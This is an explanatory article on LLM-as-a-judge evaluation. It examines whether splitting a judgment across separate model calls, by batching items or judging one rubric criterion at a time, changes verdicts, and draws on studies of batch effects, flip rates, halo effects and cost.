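# Does splitting a judgment across separate model calls change what gets judged?

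## What it means to split a judgment, and what could change

A model judge is a language model that returns a verdict on the material it receives. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes four forms of verdict: a score, a yes or no, a choice between two candidates, and a choice from a list. Researchers and companies use model judges to grade answers, moderate comments and compare chatbots, because expert graders are expensive and older automatic measures mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text.

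A developer can ask a model to make a whole judgment in one request, or divide it among several requests and combine the results. Dividing it can change the question, even though it seems more careful. For example, if a model checks twenty statements one at a time, it judges whether each is true, but not whether together they make good advice.

The practice draws on two recent ideas, factored cognition and model judges. From 2018, the research organisation Ought worked on factored cognition, which its *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking a sophisticated reasoning task into many small, mostly independent ones. Model judges spread in 2023 with MT-Bench, where a model gave one overall judgment of a chatbot's answer, and G-Eval, where a model scored separate dimensions of a text. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) places the shift from overall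 impressions to explicit criteria in the same period.

### Calls and contexts

A call is one request to a model. Its context is all the text the model can draw on while it writes its response. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the context to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. The guide counts the response itself as part of the context, so a judge that writes ten verdicts in one call can draw on the first nine when it writes the tenth.

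Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the service as stateless by default, so a developer who wants to continue a conversation has to send all of it again. In a second call, the model can therefore use only what it learned in training and what the developer sends, which may or may not include the first call. The developer can also write the earlier turns by hand, including replies that the model never gave. A feature now in beta lets the service store the conversation for a few minutes, so that later requests carry only the new messages.

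### One medical reply, seven divisions

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot gives a 700-word reply, and a judge grades it using a rubric, which is a list of requirements called criteria. One criterion might be "warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure".

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, divides this kind of job by criterion. Its grader prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, goes out once for every criterion. Each call contains the conversation and a single rubric entry, and the model returns a short explanation and a true or false. Other divisions of the same job are possible:

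| Division by | What one call contains | What it returns | How the parts become a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | This reply alone, out of a stack of 25 | A grade | The grades stand side by side |
| Criterion | The conversation and one rubric entry | Met or not met | A program adds up points |
| Claim | One statement from the reply, with evidence | Supported or not | A program takes the share of supported claims |
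| Sub-question | "Does ibuprofen interact with lisinopril?" | A short answer | A further call assembles the answers |
| Stage | The output of the previous stage | Extracted claims, then checks, then a grade | The last stage gives the verdict |
| Role | The reply and a role, such as pharmacist | A review | A vote, or a call that reads all the reviews |
| Opposing side | The reply and a side to argue | An argument | A judge reads both sides and decides, as in debate |

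The rows overlap in practice. A claim checker is usually also a pipeline, a series of stages that each use the output of earlier ones, because one call has to extract the claims before others can check them. Only division by item doesn't require combining the results into a final verdict. The alternative to dividing by item is to put all 25 replies in a single prompt and get 25 grades in one response.

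### Where the result can change

Here x stands for everything the judge could read: the man's question, the reply, the rubric, and any reference text. J stands for the judge, meaning a model together with its instructions. A whole judgment is J(x), one call that reads all the material and returns the overall verdict. A split judgment is g(J1(x1), ..., Jk(xk)). In each of the k calls, a judge Ji with its own instructions reads its own material xi, and the aggregation rule g combines the partial verdicts into one result. In a pipeline, x2 may contain the output of J1. The rule g may be an arithmetic formula or another model call.

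The material xi can change a verdict even when the instructions stay the same. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, show this with a student's one-line answer to a biology question, which a human grader had marked correct. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, graded it CORRECT with probability 0.97 when the prompt held no other answers, but PARTIAL with probability 1.00 when it was item 14 in a prompt of 25 answers. In the medical example, the risk is that a call contains too little. A paragraph that recommends ibuprofen looks harmless to a judge whose call leaves out the question in which the man named his other drug.

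Instructions can change a verdict on identical material. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and varied what the judge had to list. In one design, the judge listed the candidate's claims and checked each against the reference. In another, it listed the reference's claims and checked whether the candidate covered them. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers, half of the candidate answers left out part of the reference. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of those incomplete answers when it listed the candidate's claims and 87% when it listed the reference's. Every design ran in a single call, so the number of calls did not cause the difference.

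Changing the rule g can change a score even when the reply stays the same. For example, a reply that names only raised blood pressure earns all 6 points for the criterion "names at least one of stomach bleeding, kidney damage or raised blood pressure". If that criterion is split into three worth 2 points each, the same reply earns 2. If the original criterion had required all three risks, splitting it would have raised the reply's score from 0 to 2. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria in the physician-written rubrics of HealthBench Professional and had the same graders regrade the same replies. In the conversations that contained such criteria, splitting "at least one of" lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, and splitting "all of" raised them by 18.9. The instructions Ji also changed, because each call now dealt with a smaller requirement,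 but a grader that had only become stricter or more lenient would have moved scores in the same direction for both kinds of criteria. The ranking of the six general-purpose language models that had written the replies did not change. Dixit and Hosseini add that the original rule may have been right, since a physician who wrote "at least one of" may have meant it.

### Two expectations

People who favour splitting expect it to make the model attend to each part of the judgment. A model judging a reply against a twelve-entry rubric in one prompt may give some entries little attention, or let a good overall impression of the reply raise every rating (the halo effect). With one criterion per call, the model has little else to attend to. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that separately checkable criteria make assessments more reliable and easier to interpret.

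The contrary expectation is that splitting loses information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this formally for systems in which several model calls pass messages. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that the calls produce from C. Then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. A perfect reader of C could write out M and then decide exactly as a reader of M would, so it can never do worse. Partial verdicts are such messages, and a rule g that works only from them cannot recover what they left out.

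Some information exists only in combination, so separate calls can miss it. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example equivalent to asking whether three fair coins show an odd number of heads. Any two coins reveal nothing about the answer, but all three settle it. Drug interactions are somewhat similar. Splitting also creates more chances for error. If each of twelve calls is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all twelve are right only 54% of the time, which matters a lot when the reply has to pass every criterion.

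The inequality does not settle the question, because it assumes a perfect reader. Real models use long or cluttered contexts badly, and Tran and Kiela point out that the theory does not rank a badly used full context above or below a set of well-made messages. Experiments would have to show which expectation holds, and the answer may well differ between a 700-word reply and a 70-page file.

### Three results that look alike

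If an experiment finds that a split judge and a whole judge differ, the result could mean any of three things, each requiring a different response.

Splitting a judgment may measure the same property more accurately. Showing this requires labels set independently of both the split and the single-call procedure. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) contains a modest example, in which one scoring call per concept reached 81.5 on the MEMERAG benchmark, against 80.2 for one call that scored all the criteria together.

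Two procedures may also be equally accurate and still decide individual cases differently. The flip rate is the share of items whose decision differs between two ways of running the same evaluation. For decisions with two possible values, Xie and Alanwar give the identity F = eA + eB − 2eAB, where eA and eB are the error rates of procedures A and B and eAB is the share of items that both get wrong. It holds because two wrong answers to the same yes-or-no question must match, so the decisions differ exactly when one procedure errs and the other does not. If both procedures misjudge 30 replies out of 100, the flip rate is zero when they misjudge the same 30 and 60% when the two sets do not overlap. At the error rates in their experiments, 20 to 38%, two equally accurate procedures could have any flip rate from zero up to a maximum of 41 to 74%. These differences matter to a student whose grade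 changes, even if an operator who reports only average scores can ignore them.

Finally, splitting a judgment could change what is being judged. Zhang separates factual precision (whether the reference backs every claim in the answer) from completeness (whether the answer covers what the reference contains). For example, an answer that says only that the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified on December 6, 1865 is precise, but it is incomplete if the reference also covers the amendment's passage through Congress. On 60 answers, Zhang scored the same GPT-4.1 verdicts against two sets of labels. Under labels that required completeness, listing the reference's claims got 56 right and listing the answer's claims got 49. Under Zhang's own, looser labels, the order reversed, with 51 and 54 right. The exact counts deserve little weight because the sample is small and one person did the labelling. But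 the reversal came entirely from nine answers that were correct but not exhaustive, and a better judge could not settle how those nine should be labelled. In the medical example, a reply that makes no false statement but doesn't warn about kidneys would likewise be precise but incomplete.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of split and whole judgments should use the same model, the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions, a design Zhang calls "prompt-controlled". Matching the detail of the instructions is the hardest part. Zhang's whole-judgment prompt mentioned completeness, but the first prompt for listing the candidate's claims did not, and that difference alone could have produced a gap. With a second version that mentioned completeness, Opus 4.6 was still only 78% accurate on a 50-answer sample, compared with 88 to 94% for the whole-judgment prompts, so this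 kind of wording difference probably didn't cause the gap.

A flip rate also needs a baseline, since judges change their verdicts for trivial reasons. Xie and Alanwar found that renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction, whichever had the larger effect, flipped 4.2 to 8.4% of decisions on their two harder tasks. A split that flips 6% of decisions may therefore have no more effect than a new prompt. Verdicts also change when the question is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times each which of two answers was better, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the runs departed from the majority verdict. This was a severe test, because the answers were close in quality and their order varied at random between runs. Yagubyan also calls this figure a flip rate, but it measures departures from a majority. If 14% of runs on an item depart from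 the majority and only two verdicts are possible, two single runs disagree about 24% of the time.

Twelve calls also use more computation than one, because each reads the conversation and writes its own explanation. Models tend to do better when they write more before answering or when someone takes a vote over several attempts. An advantage for the split may therefore come entirely from the extra tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, rather than from dividing the judgment. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a strict rule for systems of several communicating models, which credits a gain only against a baseline that used at least as much of the declared resources. These include thinking tokens, total tokens, money and time. Matching two systems on one resource may not match them on another, since a criterion-by-criterion judge may use most of its tokens rereading. Across the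 published studies in the audit, a multi-model system beat a single attempt by one model in 123 comparisons, and in 53 of them the lead vanished once the single model could also draw several samples.

Tran and Kiela gave a single call and a pipeline of calls the same total number of thinking tokens on questions that require several steps of reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single call averaged 39.0% correct across four models and two question sets, and the pipeline averaged 37.6%. With only 100, too few for much reasoning, the pipeline averaged 36.4% and the single call 29.0%. Both papers study problem solving, and neither measures how much of a gain in judging comes from computation, but they do show that the baseline should use the same amount of it. For the ibuprofen reply, the twelve criterion calls should be compared with a whole judgment that has the same token budget, spent on longer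 reasoning or on repeated runs and a vote. The MEMERAG comparison tested one scoring call against several, so it leaves open whether separating the concepts or using more computation produced the extra 1.3 points.

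## Judging items alone or together in one prompt

A developer with 2,000 student answers to grade can send 2,000 requests, or put 25 answers in each prompt and send 80. Putting several items in one prompt is called batching. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) proposed it in *Batch Prompting* as a way to save tokens and time. The developer sends the instructions once per batch instead of once per item. In its content-moderation guide, Anthropic bases its cost estimates for a billion posts a month on this kind of prompt.

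Batching also allows a simple test of what splitting does. A researcher can keep the item, the instruction and the judge the same and change only the other items in the prompt. If the verdict depends only on the item, it should not change.

### Same item, different neighbours

Xie and Alanwar ran this test on three tasks with 2,000 items each:

- **Harm:** the judge rated social-media comments on a five-level scale, and a comment counted as harmful from the level of personal insults upwards.
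- **Grading:** the judge compared short answers to science questions with a reference answer, and the decision was whether the answer was fully correct.
- **Stars:** the judge guessed from the text of a Yelp review how many stars the customer gave, and the decision was whether it was at least four.

Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and then in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into 80 batches three separate times. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not change a verdict. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters later repeated the harm and grading tasks. The baselines were again renamed item labels and a reworded instruction, with the batches unchanged.

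| Task | Judges | Decisions changed by a new random batch | Largest baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and grading | Five models, 4–9 billion parameters | 11–22% | 4.2–8.4% | 6.5–13.3 |
| Harm and grading | Four models, 14–32 billion parameters | 6–15% | 1.8–5.5% | 4.2–9.1 |
| Stars | Five models, 4–9 billion parameters | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% | 1.4–2.0 |

The judge was told in the grading prompt that each answer is graded on its own, but the other answers still affected its verdicts. A larger model doesn't reliably fix this. Qwen3-32B changed 14.6% of its harm decisions, about as many as Qwen3-8B. Size may matter more when the prompt holds several criteria instead of several items. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), batching criteria weakened a 3-billion-parameter judge more than a 20-billion-parameter one.

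These nine judges are all fairly small open models. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found similar effects in a larger open model and a commercial one. The models read titles and abstracts to decide which studies belonged in a literature review. Moving from one study per call to 20 changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review. Each condition ran only once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Neither experiment included a frontier model from late 2026.

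### Equal accuracy, different decisions

A developer who checked the batched judge against human labels might notice little difference. Xie and Alanwar measured agreement with the labels by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For hate speech, this is the probability that the judge rates a random comment that people labelled as hateful above a random one that they didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When judging items one at a time, the five smaller models scored 0.72 to 0.83 on harm and grading. Batching changed these scores by -0.033 to +0.010, even though a new batch changed 11 to 22% of the decisions.

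Suppose a judge is wrong on 25% of 2,000 items when it judges them one at a time (eA) and on 25% when it judges them in batches (eB), and 13% of its decisions differ between the two (F). The identity F = eA + eB − 2eAB then gives the share it gets wrong both ways, eAB = (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.13)/2 = 0.185. So the judge gets 370 items wrong both ways, another 130 wrong only when they are alone, and a different 130 wrong only in batches. Its accuracy is 75% either way, but 260 items get a different decision.

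AUROC also doesn't depend on where the decision threshold falls. Gemma-4, one of the five smaller models, flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when given them one at a time and 31% when given them in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835. A moderation service that switched to batches to save money would flag over a third fewer comments, and checking AUROC would not reveal the drop.

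Some aggregate measures can improve even when most of the changed decisions get worse. In one of the reviews that Hida and colleagues tested, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46. F2 combines precision with recall, the share of relevant studies found, and gives recall more weight. Llama moved 101 studies from "exclude" to "include", but only 29 of them belonged there. Overall, 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. A reviewer who mainly fears missing a study may accept that trade, but couldn't see it from the F2 score alone.

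Ranking measures have the same weakness. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) compared five trained models that score several documents in one prompt. The five were almost equal on a standard measure of ranking quality. But when the documents were reordered, the sets that passed a fixed score threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the model.

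### Order, slot and membership

Xie and Alanwar call a judge separable if its verdict on an item never depends on the rest of the batch or on the item's position in it. Formally, if Yi(c) is the verdict on item i in arrangement c, then Yi(c) = Yi(c′) for every item i and any two arrangements c and c′. Nothing guarantees this in an ordinary language model, because each verdict can depend on the whole batch and on the verdicts already written.

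An arrangement consists of the other items in the prompt (membership), their order, and the judged item's own position (its slot). Xie and Alanwar separated these by changing only some at a time. They shuffled the other items while the judged item kept its slot, shuffled the whole batch, replaced the other items while the judged item kept its slot, or drew an entirely new batch.

For Qwen3-4B on the harm task, shuffling the same 25 comments changed 12.3% of decisions, and drawing a new batch changed 13.1%. The 0.8-point difference comes only from which comments were in the batch, averaged over all orders and positions. Most of the changes would therefore have occurred with the same comments in a different order.

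In the five smaller models too, the order of the neighbours accounted for 62 to 80% of the flips on harm and grading, and membership for 0 to 14%. Because the membership effect is so small, the first evidence for it was shaky. The effect passed a test that Xie and Alanwar had fixed in advance, but became borderline once they corrected the weight the test gave to the first slot. A later experiment with nine different orders of every batch found a membership effect above zero for all five models on both tasks.

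When only the neighbours' order changed, 4.0% of decisions in the first slot changed, compared with about 10 to 12% in the other slots tested. The judge writes the first slot's verdict before any other, which suggests that its earlier verdicts cause some of the changes in the later slots.

### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

A batch can influence a verdict through the texts of the other items or through the verdicts the judge has already written. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar stopped the judge just before it wrote the verdict digit for a chosen item, edited the preceding text, and measured the probability the judge then gave each possible digit. They did this for 200 items per task, each placed once in the middle of a batch and once at the end.

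Replacing only the earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions on harm and grading. Replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9 to 26%. Replacing both changed 9 to 22%, less than the sum of the two separate effects. Part of each separate effect may therefore come from pairing verdicts with texts they don't belong to.

The content of the earlier verdicts also affects decisions. Lowering all of them by one level changed 8 to 54% of decisions, while replacing them with the verdicts the same neighbours received when judged alone changed only 2 to 12%.

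Earlier verdicts also affect later ones when a model judges items one at a time in a single conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models for yes-or-no judgments about code, online posts and nutrition, either in a clean conversation or after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items where the model was already uncertain.

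In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok grade real reading reports from 50 students, either independently or with all the earlier reports and grades in its history. The history changed the distribution of grades (p < 0.001). Independent grading also identified more of the reports that teaching assistants had marked low, placing 41.7% of them in the bottom fifth, compared with 33.3% and 25.0% for the two sequential orders. This comparison is weak evidence, because the percentages fit five, four and three reports out of twelve.

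The direction of the effect is less clear. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, mostly found contrast, in which documents got lower relevance scores after highly relevant ones, but one model did the opposite in longer batches. Hida and colleagues found that batching made Llama include more studies in the four reviews where few belonged, but 25 points fewer in the one review where about half did. Llama may have tended toward a middling number of inclusions in each batch, though a single balanced review isn't enough to establish that.

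### Why small shifts flip many decisions

If the judge gives each item an underlying score and decides yes when the score passes a threshold, a small shift in the scores flips only the decisions on items that were already close to the threshold. The number of flipped decisions grows in proportion to the typical size of the shift, which is the square root of its variance.

Xie and Alanwar calculate how often the batch changes a decision when scores are normally distributed. Let D be the share of the variance in scores that comes from the batch instead of the item. If the threshold splits the items in half, the decision differs between two random batches for a share arccos(1 − D)/π of items, which is about √(2D)/π when D is small. A batch effect that accounts for 1% of the variance therefore changes 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% changes 14.4%. They estimated D at 0.06 to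 0.24 for the five smaller models on harm and grading, and at under 0.01 on star ratings.

The loss in AUROC, by contrast, grows in proportion to the variance itself. For a judge with an AUROC of 0.80, batch effects that make up 10% of the variance within each class would lower the AUROC by only about 0.012, but they could flip up to 14% of the decisions in a class.

### What voting leaves

To reduce flips between two partitions, Xie and Alanwar judged each batch in nine different orders and took a majority vote. This required nine times as many model calls, and 52 to 60% of the flips remained. Shuffling a batch can't average out the effect of its membership, because each item keeps the same neighbours. A majority vote also discards how close each score was to the threshold. Xie and Alanwar's model predicts that 42 to 45% of the flips would remain even with no membership effect.

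Voting over batches with entirely different companion items averages out the random effect of which items share the prompt, but it keeps any systematic difference between judging an item in a batch and judging it alone. If the judge marks an answer correct when it is alone but partially correct in 80% of random batches, a majority vote over fifteen batches will return "partially correct" more than 99% of the time.

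Much of the disagreement between batched and single-item decisions was systematic. Decisions from a single random batch differed from single-item decisions on 16.0% of items, averaged over the five models and two tasks. The majority vote across fifteen batches still differed on 12.6%. Moving the threshold so that batches produced as many positive decisions as single-item judging reduced the disagreement only to 10.4%.

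Judging items separately removes the influence of the other items in the prompt, which matters for fairness between students, but whether it also makes the grades more accurate depends on the model and the task. Xie and Alanwar took the items where the single-item verdict differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches and checked both verdicts against the human labels. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority was right more often, in one case on 83% of those items.

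### When batching is worth it

The best argument for batching is cost. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets that trained coders had labelled. With up to 100 tweets in a prompt, six of the eight stayed within 2 points of their accuracy on single tweets, and their token costs were over 80% lower. At 250 tweets or more, two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points.

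Pipal and colleagues point out that the errors from moderate batching are smaller than the disagreement between the human coders. They measured accuracy, not how often labels changed, so many individual labels may still have changed. Such changes are often acceptable to a researcher who wants the share of tweets that take a certain position, as long as the errors don't all lean one way, as Gemma-4's did.

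Batching is also fairly safe when the items are unambiguous. On star ratings, where the judges' AUROC was 0.96, few decisions changed. The written rating still changed for 16 to 21% of reviews, but mostly between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold. A judge's confidence is a less useful guide to whether batching is safe. On harm and grading, a new batch changed 6 to 21% of decisions even among items the judge had been sure about when judging them alone.

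Seeing other items can help when the task is a comparison. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BatchEval*, argue that human graders calibrate partly by comparing samples, and report that their batched method correlates 10.5% better with human ratings than the best earlier method, at 64% of the cost. Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, had GPT-4o score passages for legal searches and measured how well the scores ranked the top ten. With one score per passage, judging one by one did slightly better than batching, 44.9% against 43.8%. When fifteen scores per passage were averaged, the best batched method reached 51.3% and one-by-one judging only 46.8%. The advantage therefore came from combining batching with repeated scoring, and very large batches removed it. With 90 passages in a prompt, the models could barely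 tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones near the end of the prompt.

A ranking is relative, so it should take the other candidates into account. But whether a student's answer matches the reference doesn't depend on what other students wrote.

The larger models in Xie and Alanwar's experiment seem to offer only weak further support for batching. Their AUROC on the harm task rose by 0.011 to 0.057 in batches, where they spread their ratings more. When they rated comments alone, they put 36 to 52% of them on the same level, and these ties lower AUROC. Most of the gain disappears if the developer breaks the ties by averaging the levels, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. With that score, batching changed AUROC by between -0.011 and +0.012.

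### Keeping items apart at lower cost

Using smaller batches reduces the differences only somewhat. With five items in a prompt, 9 to 16% of harm and grading decisions differed from those made on single items, compared with 12 to 23% with fifty items.

A cached prefix works better. Every single-item call begins with the same instructions, and a provider can store the processed instructions and charge less for reusing them. Let S be the number of shared tokens, L the tokens per item, k the batch size and r the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. Leaving aside output and the one-time cost of storing the prefix, the input cost per item is:

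- rS + L for single items with a cached prefix
- S/k + L for batches without a cache
- rS/k + L for batches with a cached prefix

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists values of r, the price of a cached input token relative to an uncached one, between 0.025 and 0.1, depending on the model. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens per item, judging items alone without a cache costs 2,100 token-equivalents per item, while an uncached batch of 25 costs 180 per item. Judging items alone with cached instructions costs 300 per item when r is 0.1 and 150 when r is 0.025. Separate cached calls are cheaper than uncached batches of k items whenever r is below 1/k. A cached batch is cheaper still, at 102 to 108 per item, but caching provides most of the original saving without putting several items in one prompt.

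Caching requires all the shared text to come before the item, and Xie and Alanwar note that commercial providers cache only prefixes above a minimum length, from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. Developers can also save money by accepting slower results. In Anthropic's *Batch processing*, "batch" means a group of separate requests that the company handles independently and returns later, so the items never share a prompt. In 2025, Anthropic charged half the standard price for these requests.

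Developers who run their own models can also restrict the model's attention so that each item and its verdict draw only on the instructions and that item, or train the judge to depend less on the order of the items. Frohmann and colleagues penalised a model during training whenever its score for a document changed with the order. After that training, scoring the documents in a single order gave more stable selections than averaging the untrained model's scores over ten orders, although some dependence on order remained.

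A developer who still prefers to batch can measure the effect without human labels. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging the same items alone and in two random partitions, then reporting how many decisions differ alongside a baseline, such as how many change when the labels are renamed.

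## Judging one criterion at a time

Several criteria can share a prompt just as several items can, but the criteria all concern the same reply. In a whole-rubric call, a judge reads the ibuprofen reply once and writes twelve verdicts, whereas with one criterion per call it reads the reply twelve times. Both methods return a verdict on every criterion, so a researcher can compare their verdicts one by one before adding up points.

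This comparison tests whether splitting makes a judge more diligent. A judge that rates several criteria in one prompt may give worse verdicts either because earlier ratings influence later ones or because its attention is spread too thin. These explanations predict different errors. If earlier ratings are the cause, the first verdict should be unaffected, because nothing precedes it. If limited attention is the cause, any verdict may be worse, and longer lists should lead to more errors.

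### Earlier ratings and the halo effect

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, gave early evidence that ratings in one response influence each other. They used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that experts had rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. They asked GPT-4 for all four ratings in one response, in that order. The experts' ratings for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.315, but GPT-4's correlated at 0.979, so it was giving almost the same rating twice. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and such a narrow range tends to lower the correlation.

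A correlation can't show whether the first rating influenced the second or a general impression of the summary produced both. Stureborg and colleagues therefore moved coherence through the four positions in the response, this time with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and measured how well the coherence ratings agreed with the experts' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put the summaries in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Agreement was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 last. It fell only slightly in later positions, and not quite steadily, and both models date from 2023.

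The halo effect is hard to measure because good essays tend to be good in several respects at once. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the halo effect from real quality in an audit whose hypotheses and decision rules were pre-registered before any data was collected. Twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, giving each essay five scores, one for each skill, in a single call. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on several skills, that suggests a halo. Sunkavalli measured the halo as the average correlation between these prediction errors across pairs of skills.

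The judges averaged 0.26 on this measure, compared with 0.15 for trained human raters. The gap was just over the 0.10 margin that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the humans had scored different essays, in English, on different traits. When the judges scored those same two sets of English essays on the same traits, the median judge's halo was lower than either human rater's. On the first set, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median judge had 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

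The human figures had also risen, from between 0.00 and 0.26, only because Sunkavalli now fitted the statistical model to humans and judges together. A measure that changes this much can't support a fine comparison. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that the judges show more halo than trained raters, and leaves the question unresolved until someone repeats the matched comparison as a registered test. Sunkavalli began the matched check only after seeing the first result, and concedes that one in the judges' favour might not have prompted it.

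Separate calls reduced the measured halo for five of six low-priced judges. The six judges scored 125 of the Brazilian essays again with one skill per call, and their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This test was an exploratory addition to the audit and did not measure accuracy. The Claude Sonnet and Opus models in the audit had less to gain from separate calls, because their halo was only 0.15 to 0.22 when they gave all five scores at once. That is about as low as the cheaper judges' halo with separate calls.

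### Three direct comparisons

Three experiments from 2026 ran the same judges both ways and checked the verdicts against labels. Their results disagree.

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit from splitting. Judges decided whether a response met each requirement in its instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. They saw either the whole list of requirements or one requirement per call, and gave a verdict either straight away or after writing out their reasons. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements the response met and its accuracy on those the response didn't meet, so guessing gives 50%.

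| Judge | Reasons first? | Whole list | One requirement per call | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 61.0% | 69.0% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 69.9% | 77.4% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.4% | 75.5% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 70.4% | 82.2% | 11.7 |

Writing out reasons improved results by 7 to 9 points under either method. For Qwen, a whole-list call with reasons did slightly better than separate calls without reasons.

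The way Pan and colleagues chose the requirements favours splitting, though. Four models first judged every list in a single pass, and Pan and colleagues kept only the requirements on which the models disagreed. The same models then judged those requirements one at a time, and where they now agreed, their verdict became the label. This produced the labels for 2,034 of the 3,486 requirements in the test. For those requirements, the test partly measures whether a judge working one requirement at a time agrees with other judges working the same way.

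The remaining labels came from two reasoning models that reviewed the four models' arguments, and separate calls also did better on those cases. Two people checked a sample of 160 labels and agreed with 85% of them. So the advantage is probably real, but it applies to difficult cases. Only about one in six of the 20,685 requirements Pan and colleagues collected ended up in the test. If splitting made no difference to the others, a 12-point gain on a sixth of the requirements would be roughly 2 points overall.

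*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared the two methods in judges that supply rewards for training other models. The judges graded answers to medical and scientific questions, and their accuracy was measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. The eight settings combined two judges, two models in training and two subjects. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven settings and made repeated judgments less consistent, also in seven.

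The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, was more permissive when given the whole rubric. It correctly marked more criteria as met, but also wrongly marked more as met. This did limited harm in practice, since models trained on whole-rubric verdicts still had the higher average test score in 6 of 16 comparisons.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found almost no difference in accuracy between judging one criterion at a time and reading the whole rubric. They ran three fast, lower-priced models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on nine sets of material that people had already rated, including chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies, essays and dialogues. There were 5,003 verdicts per judge. After correction for the number of tests, 2 of the 27 comparisons between the methods were significant. Both came from ELLIPSE, a set of 258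 essays by language learners, rated for six traits. Reading the whole rubric raised Luna's accuracy on those essays by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1.

These gains started from very low agreement. With one criterion per call, Luna chose the same level as the human raters for only 14.1% of ratings and Gemini for 29.8%, while a single human rater matched the others 51.4% of the time. Both models were far too harsh, and seeing the whole rubric made them slightly less so. Luna's average rating went from 1.28 levels below the human average to 1.05, and Gemini's from 0.77 to 0.67. DeepSeek became a little harsher and did not improve.

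Luna's improvement was also uneven. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. The overall gain may therefore reflect a change in severity more than a better reading of the essays. Greater leniency improves accuracy when a judge is too harsh, as on ELLIPSE, but lowers it when the judge is already too lenient.

On the other eight sets combined, whole-rubric judging changed accuracy by -0.5 points for Luna, -0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, all within the margin of error. The two notable losses on individual sets were 5.3 points for Luna on answers to general questions and 4.5 for Gemini on assistant replies. Neither was significant after the main correction, although Luna's was in an alternative test.

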